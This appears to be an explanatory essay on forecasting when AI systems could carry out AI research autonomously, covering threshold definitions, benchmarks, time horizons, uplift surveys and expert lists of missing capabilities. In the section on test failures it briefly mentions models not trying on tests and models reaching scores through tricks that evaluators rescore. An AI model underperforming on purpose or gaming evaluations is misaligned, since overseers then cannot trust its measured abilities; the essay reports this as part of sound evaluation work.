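# How to judge whether AI will cross the threshold to autonomous research when it is unclear which capabilities are missing

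## What exactly is being forecast, and what is unknown about it?

AI research is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable by finding better ways to train them, testing those methods in experiments, and building the software the experiments run on. AI systems already do much of this work, especially the programming. Forecasters want to know when they will be able to do all of it, from choosing the questions to interpreting the results, without human researchers. The level of ability at which this autonomous AI research becomes possible is an example of a capability threshold, a level at which something important changes. The date matters because AI systems that improve AI could speed up progress enormously, a prospect that Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) and many others discuss as an "intelligence explosion".

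The question is when an AI company could continue its research without human researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) answered "not yet" in October and named carrying a research project from start to finish as an obvious gap. A month later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI researchers able to replace the best human ones would probably arrive during 2027. Both could be right, since the first answer concerns the present and the second the following year, but nobody can check either without knowing what counts as arrival.

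### The parts of AI research

Suppose a team at an AI company suspects that its model fails at long tasks because training rewards only the final answer. Someone has to decide that this problem deserves attention ahead of dozens of others. The team then designs an experiment by choosing a small model, a change to the reward and a comparison that would reveal a difference. Engineers write the code, start the runs on a cluster of chips and watch for faults. Someone then has to interpret the results, since an improvement may be real, come from a lucky setting or vanish in a model a hundred times larger. Finally, the team decides what to do next, which may be to drop the idea or to commit a large part of the company's computing budget to it.

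Forecasters use "research taste" to mean skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. Writing code to an exact specification requires much less of it. Such a task is well-specified, meaning that it has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), not much current AI research is straightforwardly of this kind, since most of it needs either expensive experiments to check the answer or a fair amount of taste. The exceptions include building internal tools and writing a faster version of an experiment that someone has already specified precisely.

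The research group Epoch AI has divided the work much more finely, into six categories and over sixty tasks. One category, for running things, covers watching training runs for faults, keeping clusters of chips healthy and keeping the service to customers stable. Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. As Epoch AI acknowledges, the list does not establish which tasks AI must take over before progress accelerates sharply. Human researchers write memos to summarise what they have learned, for example, but AI systems with other ways of exchanging information might never need to. Future systems might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, in which case a list of human tasks would miss most of what mattered.

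### Definitions of the threshold

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) counts AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the figure "pretty arbitrary" and sets three other milestones around full automation. Adequacy is the earliest point at which AI systems could make any progress at all without people. Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors multiply the harvest but would produce nothing without people. At parity, removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would speed up progress, much as a human partner now hinders a chess computer.

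Let *B* be a company's yearly progress with people and AI systems together, *H* its progress with people alone, and *A* its progress with AI systems alone. Adequacy means *A* > 0, parity means *A* > *H*, the 25% test means *A* > 0.75*B*, and supremacy means *A* > *B*. If *B* is 100, *H* is 40 and *A* is 45, the company has passed parity, but it would lose 55% of its progress by dismissing its staff, far more than the 25% test allows.

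The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones that split the work by type. One is the Automated Coder (AC), which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places at the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AC is in effect parity for coding only. The group's model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), requires the AI coders to match an all-human coding staff while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. A company with an AC could still need people to decide which experiments are worth running.

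The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) covers that remaining part. Lifland and colleagues place it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a harder test than parity, because no company employs only the world's best researchers.

An older milestone, the superhuman coder, set a higher bar for coding than AC does. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) required that a company be able to use 5% of its computing power to run thirty AI agents for every human research engineer, each doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer.

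Companies are unlikely to run any of these tests, since each would mean sending the staff away to see what happened. Cotra points out that adequacy in particular could be reached without anyone noticing, because nobody would hand research over to systems that could only just do it. In April 2026 Cotra guessed that AI agents left to themselves would get catastrophically stuck within weeks, but would not have been "totally shocked" to learn that the milestone had already passed. The pace of progress is easier to observe, and a threshold in the AI company Anthropic's safety policy refers to that instead.

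The choice of definition can change a forecast a lot. According to Cotra, it can "double or triple" the time to the median date (the one with even odds on either side) for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Cotra expects adequacy within about two years of April 2026, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. Choosing between similar definitions makes less difference. In spring 2026, the Redwood Research forecast gave a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and about 26% for a stricter version in which dismissing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. The two figures are close presumably because the forecaster expects the stricter milestone to follow soon after the looser one.

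Wording alone can have a larger effect than either. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites, the median date for machines outperforming people at every possible task was 2047, while the median date for the automation of all human occupations was 2116. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably also do every job, so the phrasing probably accounts for most of the 69-year gap. The survey asked about AI in general, but wording can affect forecasts about AI research in the same way.

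Most of these forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no catastrophe, no serious disruption to supplies and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. Lifland and colleagues likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their dates estimate when the technology could cross the threshold if developers pressed on. A deliberate pause would delay the actual date, but that delay would not show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

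### The measures

To say how far away a threshold lies, a forecaster needs some scale of distance, and the literature uses several.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. RE-Bench, for example, consists of AI research engineering tasks such as making code run faster. The median person scores 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight. Lifland and Jurkovic put the highest achievable score at about 1.67 on average and set the saturation point at 1.5. Past that point, scores are so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates strong systems, and AI systems may keep improving with little change in their scores.

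A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In early 2025 the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, so it completed about four in five tasks that take a skilled person that long. The figure does not measure how long the AI itself works, and it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The Redwood Research author estimated in spring 2026 that 50% time horizons were about twenty times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on the standard test suite of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

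Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, with 1 meaning no speed-up. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and found a median self-reported uplift of 3 in speed, but only 1.4 to 2 in the value of the work. This is likely in part because people use AI for tasks that are now quick to do but not important, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data. Even the lower figures may be too high, since people in an earlier METR experiment overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

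When a company's staff work faster, its overall progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also take computing power and time. How much smaller is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough.

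Two further scales are meant to capture capability in a single number. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer trains with three times as much compute, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown sixfold. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, so it can keep rising after some of them saturate. Neither scale specifies the level at which autonomous AI research begins, so the forecaster has to choose one.

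### Where the threshold lies, and how fast systems approach it

Where the threshold lies and how fast AI is approaching it are separate unknowns, and forecasters can agree on one while disagreeing widely on the other. Lifland and Jurkovic both started from the 15-minute time horizon of early 2025, and both thought it was doubling about every 4.5 months. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic estimated a month and a half. In working hours, a month and a half is about 10 doublings from 15 minutes, and 10 years is about 16. On a steady trend, the extra doublings would take more than two years, and measuring the trend could not have settled the disagreement. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, was just as unsure whether a one-month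 time horizon would be enough or whether it would take 100 years.

Most new evidence is about the speed of progress. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. If that pace holds, the wait for any fixed threshold will be half as long as at the historical pace, but we still don't know how long that is. The acceleration may also be evidence about how far away the threshold is, because Lifland and colleagues attribute most of it to AI itself. If they are right, AI systems are already doing a substantial share of the research, which is some evidence that the threshold is near.

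### The latest of several dates

The position of the threshold is hard to pin down partly because research needs many abilities at once. Suppose that autonomous AI research requires a set *R* of capabilities, and that capability *i* becomes good enough on date *T<sub>i</sub>*. The crossing date *T* is then the latest of these dates:

*T* = max *T<sub>i</sub>*, over all *i* in *R*.

The probability of crossing by some year is the probability that every capability in *R* has arrived by then. It depends on how the arrivals are connected as well as on the chance of each one. Suppose there are five requirements, each with an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all five arrive is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If either all of them arrive in time or none does, the chance is 80%. A forecaster who gives even odds to these two cases ends up at about 56%.

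More computation and better training tend to improve many abilities together, so Lifland and Jurkovic treated the difficulties of their milestones as positively correlated. The correlation is unlikely to be perfect, however. The Redwood Research author finds that AI systems' taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks, and suspects that taste improves mainly in domains that developers can train on directly.

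The larger difficulty is that nobody knows what belongs in *R*. A forecaster who overlooks a requirement will be too optimistic. In the independent case, adding a sixth requirement at 80% lowers the probability from 33% to 26%. A forecaster who includes something unnecessary, as the memos might turn out to be, will be too pessimistic, since removing one of the five requirements raises the probability to 41%.

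Some capabilities may also stand in for others. Kokotajlo thought current systems were most plausibly limited in two ways, learning on the job and learning from little data, but suggested that AI companies might get round these limits by pooling what all their deployed agents learn and retraining the models often. The Redwood Research author partly made up for AI systems' poor judgement on small research projects by having them work far more thoroughly, which meant they also did much low-value work. Where such substitutes exist, more than one set of capabilities is sufficient, and the crossing date is when the first of those sets is complete.

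## Why is it hard to tell what current AI systems lack?

It is often unclear why an AI system fails at research, so forecasters can't easily identify the missing capabilities by studying its failures. In 2025 a programmer who used Claude Sonnet 3.7 at work wrote that the leading models would obviously beat the programmer in a coding competition. Yet Sonnet 3.7 could not do the programmer's job for a day, or probably even an hour, although many people with similar scores on coding and mathematics tests could have taken it over. The programmer suggested that the model might lack "taste" or "agency" but could not be more exact, and remarked that if the missing capability were easy to describe, there would already be a benchmark for it.

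Sonnet 3.7 is long out of date and its successors can do far more, but it is still hard to say what they lack, for several reasons that have little to do with any one model.

### Skills people do not notice they have

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement, which people manage without effort or awareness. They notice abstract reasoning because it is recent and feels hard.

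A list of what research requires can go wrong in the same way. It would probably include statistics and programming. It might leave out noticing that a result looks too good, or remembering that a colleague dropped a similar idea, because experienced researchers do these things without deciding to.

People can also overrate the abilities they do notice. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. This was reasonable, since a person needs planning, memory and judgement to play well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. But it could only play chess, and machines were no closer to doing most of what people do.

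A calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, which Epoch AI reproduced in 2025, shows how poor a measure of AI progress chess would have been. If researchers had measured time horizons on chess instead of software, AI systems of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or even days. The conversion from chess strength to hours is speculative, but Epoch AI thought it fair to ask whether the present focus on self-contained software tasks repeats the old mistake of judging AI by chess.

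### Tests contain what people can mark

A benchmark can include only tasks that many systems can attempt under the same conditions and that someone can score consistently. METR's tasks are self-contained and well-specified, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, contrasts such tasks with ordinary work, where tasks depend on one another, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes the result as a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks, even within computer science.

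The bias matters more because abilities improve at different rates, and developers put most effort into those they can measure. Much recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. METR's tasks may also have been close to what developers were training for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks that mattered most to the results at the time were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which OpenAI had said it was targeting in its coding models.

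The programmer concluded that progress on benchmarks is a biased guide to progress on everything else. Once someone finds a way to measure a gap, developers can work on it directly, so the gaps that remain are disproportionately the ones nobody can measure. This seems right about the direction of the bias, but its size is unknown because nobody has good measurements of the abilities that improve more slowly to compare with the faster ones.

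A score does not show which ability a system lacks. METR reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed must have had something in common besides their length, or perhaps several different things, but the time horizon doesn't show what, because it averages over all the tasks.

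METR has tried to test a wider range of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on tests that include longer and more open-ended tasks, such as designing a new evaluation for METR's researchers to judge. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Human judges are slow and expensive, and their standards can change from one year to the next.

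### One obstacle can hide another

In early 2025 the best AI systems could complete about half of METR's hour-long tasks. Most emails take much less than an hour to write, yet people still wrote nearly all of their own. Epoch AI considered slow adoption as an explanation but focused mostly on three others.

AI systems' time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds, people scored about 73% and the best AI systems a little over 40%. Epoch AI expected those systems to reach 85% within the year, so this weakness was probably temporary.

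Another was reliability. The 15-minute time horizon of Claude Sonnet 3.7 was for 80% success, and at 50% it was about an hour. Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, and it cut the length of the task to a quarter. If *h* is the 50% time horizon and *t* the length of a task, this suggests a rough rule:

odds of success = *h* / *t*.

A 99% success rate means odds of 99:1, so an AI system with a one-hour time horizon would reach it only on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR's researchers cautioned that there is too little data at such high success rates to trust the exact figure. A few mistakes are also acceptable in some emails. But the rule helps explain why a system that often completes hour-long tasks might be unfit to answer a client unsupervised.

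The explanation most relevant to hidden obstacles is a lack of context. The Epoch AI analysis looked at some emails its author had received over the previous year and asked what had stopped an AI system from answering them. The system would have lacked information about whether the author was interested in a possible job or free to talk, and it would have had no record of the conversation that another message followed up. Giving it access to a calendar would have been easy, but giving it a record of in-person conversations would have required recording much of people's daily lives, which would create security and privacy problems.

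Even if someone solved those problems too, the system might still write a poor reply because it misjudged the author's preferences or lacked expertise in the subject. As long as it did not know what the conversation was about, nobody could have found out whether it would handle the conversation well.

Research projects also have stages that depend on earlier ones. If an AI system attempts 100 projects, writes working code for 10, and runs a sound experiment in 2 of those 10, only two projects reach the stage of interpreting results. That is far too few to judge whether the system can interpret results well. If a new model writes working code for 95 of the 100 projects and still runs a sound experiment in a fifth of those, 19 projects reach that stage. A weakness in interpretation would then become visible for the first time, just after better coding had made autonomous research look close.

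### AI may get there by another route

Human chess masters examine few positions and rely on judgement to pick the promising ones. Deep Blue had much cruder judgement, but made up for it by examining far more positions when it beat Kasparov, the world champion. Anyone who had listed human-like judgement as a requirement for beating him would have identified a real deficit that turned out not to matter.

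*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* suggests that speed, breadth of knowledge and the ability to make a thousand attempts at a problem might compensate for a shortcoming or two. For example, a system that solves a problem on only 1% of its attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 300 independent attempts. This helps only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A program can do that for code with good tests, but not for 300 proposed research directions, where choosing among them is most of the problem. Making many attempts could therefore more plausibly substitute for skill in the well-specified parts of research than for research taste.

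Successes are also harder to interpret when an AI system reaches them by an unusual route. People who do well in a hard science exam tend to have other abilities that research needs, so examiners can infer a good deal from their scores. An AI system may get the same score largely because it knows an enormous amount, without having those other abilities. This is probably part of what happened to the programmer, who relied on experience with people when judging what to expect from a colleague with excellent test scores.

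### A failure may not show inability

A capable model can fail a test because it lacks a suitable tool or a large enough budget of tokens, the units of text that models read and write. To reduce this risk, METR's staff try a new model on a small separate set of tasks before running the main tests. They choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work step by step, and adjust it to remove failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task, check whether its token budget was large enough, and sometimes repair the tasks themselves. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A model could also fail because it did not try, in which case a low score would partly reflect effort rather than ability.

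The people who provide METR's comparison times have similar problems. In the original study, they succeeded at only about half of the hour-long tasks. According to Epoch AI, many of their failures seemed to come from boredom, interruptions or missing expertise, and METR's payment scheme encouraged them to guess quickly and give up early. These failures don't show that skilled programmers are unable to do an hour's programming, and failures by AI systems should be interpreted with some of the same caution.

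Passing a test is usually better evidence that a model has an ability than failing is that it lacks one. Passes can also mislead, so METR's reviewers look for runs in which a model got the score through a trick without doing the task, and rescore them. A list of missing abilities based on test failures is likely to include some that the model would have shown with better tools or more effort, so evaluators have to keep trying new ways to elicit an ability before they can establish that it is missing.

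### How evaluators lost the upper bound

Evaluators often want an upper bound on a model's ability, a level it very probably does not exceed. A company might use one to argue that a model cannot yet do something dangerous. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The method needs tasks that the model usually fails, because otherwise there is too little data to show where the curve falls.

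Under the rough rule from the email example, a perfect score gives a useful lower bound on a model's time horizon but almost no upper bound. Suppose the hardest part of a test consists of five tasks of 32 hours each, and a model solves all five. If the model's time horizon were 32 hours, it would have a 50% chance on each task and only a 3% chance of solving all five, so its true time horizon is probably longer. A time horizon of 288 hours, or about seven working weeks, would give it a 90% chance on each task and a 59% chance of solving all five. With a time horizon of 3,168 hours, or about a year and a half of work, those chances would be 99% and 95%. A perfect score would be unsurprising at either of these longer time horizons.

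In early 2026, METR's test suite had too few long tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5 to 66 hours. When the estimate was about 14.5 hours, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to something like 8 or 20.

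Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. By May, METR was warning that its existing task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Longer tasks would restore the upper bound for a while. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming someone had the time. Models also improve while a benchmark is being built, so one that takes many months to build may be close to saturation when it is finished.

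Evaluators learn which capabilities a model lacks mainly from its failures. When a model solves nearly every task in a suite, the suite no longer sets an upper bound on its abilities, and evaluators have few failures to examine, some of which may come from faulty tasks. The model's success also does not show that it could do a researcher's job, because the suite never included the messier parts of that job.

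### Perhaps nothing is missing

If nobody can name the missing ability, there is a serious possibility that it doesn't exist and that AI systems are held back only by poor access to information and by people who haven't learned to use them. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* claimed that the models o1 and o3 were mostly no better than earlier ones at problems without clear answers. Julius Simonelli, who read the draft, asked how anyone could know that, given how hard it is to measure performance on such problems. The same question applies to the programmer's claim about Sonnet 3.7, because it rested on personal experience.

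Informed people have also underestimated AI systems recently. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

However, nobody being able to name a missing ability is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose someone starts with even odds that something important is missing. If nothing is missing, nobody can correctly name a missing ability. If something is missing, there may still be a 70% chance that nobody can name it, for the reasons already given. On these numbers, the probability that something is missing falls from 50% to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%. The 70% is only a guess, but any high figure gives a similarly small change. People do have candidates,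 such as learning on the job, so the argument is mostly about whether those candidates are correct and complete.

How AI companies use their own systems is better evidence, because they have strong reasons to automate research and good access to the tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Naam estimates that time horizons at 80% success, when extrapolated from benchmarks, were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The ratios depend on a conversion from ECI scores, but such a gap suggests the benchmarks leave out something important.

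Current AI systems may lack information rather than ability. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, whereas an experienced employee can draw on earlier conversations and years of work with the same code. An AI system without this background would do badly on internal work even if it had every ability of a good researcher. This matters for forecasting because a company might supply the information within months, while a missing ability could require a new training method.

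A fair trial would give an AI system what a new researcher gets, including documents, access to colleagues, a suitable computing budget and several months to settle in. If the system eventually needed no more supervision than the researcher, that would be strong evidence that it had lacked only access. The evidence would be stronger if reviewers who didn't know which work came from the AI system judged it as good as a person's, especially on kinds of work the system had not been trained to do. If the system kept making the same kinds of mistakes across unrelated projects, however good its tools and information were, it would more likely be missing an ability, even if nobody could yet say which one.

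METR's evaluation-design task is a small piece of evidence of this kind. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So the staff could recognise a shortfall that automatic scoring would have missed, and that shortfall shrank considerably in a year.

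## Which missing capabilities have been named, and how have the lists held up?

Most published lists of what AI systems lack concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. A list for autonomous AI research might be shorter, since a system could presumably do research without being able to edit a video or follow a musical beat. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AI that can do all of AI research separately from AGI, and say that either could come first. The AGI lists are still relevant because people who think autonomous AI research is far away often point to a missing ability that they believe all skilled work requires.

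### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued that the most important missing capability was learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them 5 out of 10. Human editors improve because they notice what the audience responds to and correct their mistakes. A model could pick up some of Patel's preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended.

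Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes better instructions for the next one, who has to play from those instructions alone. Even the best instructions would not produce a saxophonist this way. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily and quickly as a person.

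Others thought AI companies could work around the problem. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, expected much of the benefit to come from memory features and from giving models access to a user's recent work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to Patel's essay, argued that people mostly learn at work by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, a process reinforcement learning could imitate. AI systems judged their own work less reliably than people did and learned less from each example (lower sample efficiency), but Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree and predicted that AI companies would fully automate AI research before their systems matched the best people at learning on the job.

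Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thinks systems that learned by imitation differ in kind from systems that keep learning. As a reader of Astral Codex Ten summarised his argument, reinforcement learning cannot turn one into the other, because developers would have to train a system to keep learning from the start. If that is right, several years of improving current models might bring them no closer to continual learning.

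A single named gap may also cover several missing abilities. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* calls sample efficiency a crude label for several intertwined abilities, and questions whether learning to drive in a few dozen hours is the same skill as settling into a new job or working out a puzzle's rule from two examples. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said more broadly on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". With labels this broad, an AI system could improve a great deal at one of the skills and people might still be unable to agree on whether the gap had closed.

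### What AI researchers named

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), eight researchers described their work and what AI would need to take it over. They named reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty as weaknesses of AI.

Their examples show why these capabilities matter for research. If an unreliable AI agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake, so its negative results are in doubt as well as its positive ones. Open-ended planning is the ability to act on an instruction such as "get this score from 75% to 80%" without being told how. Novelty is hard because people had already done most of what AI had done, whereas frontier research needs new training methods, including some that work only on very large models.

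The eight agreed that engineering would drive automation over the next five years but disagreed about how far. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could do half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and one participant called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four were in between. Owen also showed them sample test tasks, such as replacing a model's attention mechanism with a more efficient one and measuring the result. Six of the eight thought AI that could do such tasks would automate a substantial part of their working hours, and six doubted that AI could do them soon.

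A year later, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) ran a larger study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Seventeen described much the same progression, in which AI gets very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research cycles.

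Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, since AI systems can easily produce many ideas but have to discard the bad ones. A PhD student said this might be hard to train because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones in advance.

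Field and colleagues also asked whether there was already a fairly clear path to automated AI research. Researchers at leading companies mostly thought so and expected incremental improvements to be enough. Academics more often expected large obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, reasoning that enough computing power could search the possible design choices. The study's third category, for people who thought the obstacles were unknown, was empty.

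It is hard to know which group to trust. Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress first-hand, and one recalled a series of objections that had each turned out to be wrong. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics, meanwhile, said that their colleagues reward scepticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion could make them look like cranks. The sample was also small, and the interviewers used the AI model Claude to sort participants into categories.

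The participants named evidence that would change their minds. A professor suggested an AI system writing 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite much of PyTorch, the standard software library for training models. A researcher at a non-profit suggested a system that could train a model with 7 billion parameters almost unaided, even if it didn't always succeed. The PhD student wanted a system to propose a new approach to the later stages of training and show that it worked on a model of about 30 billion parameters. Only the student's test directly checks whether a system can come up with a good research idea.

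### Can AI invent a new paradigm?

Some research changes the field's basic methods, as the transformer architecture behind today's language models did. Byrnes has suggested that AI could greatly speed up ordinary research without speeding up this kind. Byrnes's example is belief propagation, an algorithm that Judea Pearl devised in 1982 for working out probabilities in a network of connected variables. It would have run on a 1960s mainframe, and social scientists had long had data to use it on. More computing power and faster programmers would not obviously have produced it sooner. If AI that can invent paradigms itself requires a new paradigm, automating the engineering might not produce it. Byrnes raised this as a possibility, without claiming it was likely.

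The example is less clear than it looked, because Robert Gallager had published essentially the same algorithm in 1962 for correcting errors in transmitted messages. Radford Neal, who with David MacKay had recognised the connection in the 1990s, pointed this out in reply to Byrnes. He drew the opposite lesson, that AI could speed up research simply by linking known ideas. Gallager had not noticed how widely the method applied, and Pearl had at first restricted it to networks without loops. Someone in the 1970s with thousands of AI readers, each comparing one paper with the problem at hand, might well have made the connection. The best evidence for Byrnes's view would be an important idea with no close precursor in the literature, and such ideas may be rare.

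Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also considers invention a missing capability. In a January 2025 interview, he listed reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning (breaking a goal into smaller goals at several levels) as missing too, and said that current systems were too inconsistent from one kind of task to another. He asked whether AI, which could play Go at the level of a world champion, could have invented the game, or arrived at relativity from what Einstein knew. He still thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

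*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* has a fairly similar list, including hierarchical planning, continual learning and reliability, but concludes that language models have made no progress on any of these problems and that nobody can say when they will be solved. So people can largely agree about what is missing and still make very different forecasts, depending on how hard they think each problem is and whether they think one advance might solve several.

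### Two attempts at a fuller list

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) combined expert interviews with a literature review and a workshop to find out what prevents AI from automating most intellectual work. The report identified eight limitations, and AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarises six:

- performance on tasks whose results are hard to check
- performance on tasks that take people a long time
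- performance in messy, complex environments
- reliability
- adaptability, including learning on the job
- original insight

AISI also suggested observable signs of progress, which most such lists lack. For tasks that are hard to check, one sign would be AI winning an essay prize judged by people. For original insight, leading journals might accept papers written by AI, or more AI-generated hypotheses might prove correct. For complex environments, AISI pointed to field tests such as Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. However, AISI mostly interviewed people who expected larger language models to be enough for AGI, so its list may leave out obstacles that more sceptical researchers would have named.

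Hendrycks and colleagues started from human psychology instead of expert opinion. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, based on over a century of research on cognitive tests, divides intelligence into broad abilities according to which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They chose ten of these abilities, made each worth up to 10 points, and adapted tests designed for people. A total of 100 means an AI system matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult on all ten abilities.

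| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storing long-term memories includes recalling yesterday's conversation or continuing to apply a correction from last week. Both models scored zero on this. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide the gap with workarounds, which the paper calls "capability contortions". The main one is a very large context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. This takes a lot of computing power and, they argue, fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

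Hendrycks and colleagues don't count such workarounds because they want to know whether AI has the same abilities as people, but a forecast of autonomous AI research should count them. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4, running inside software that lets it work as an agent, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory.

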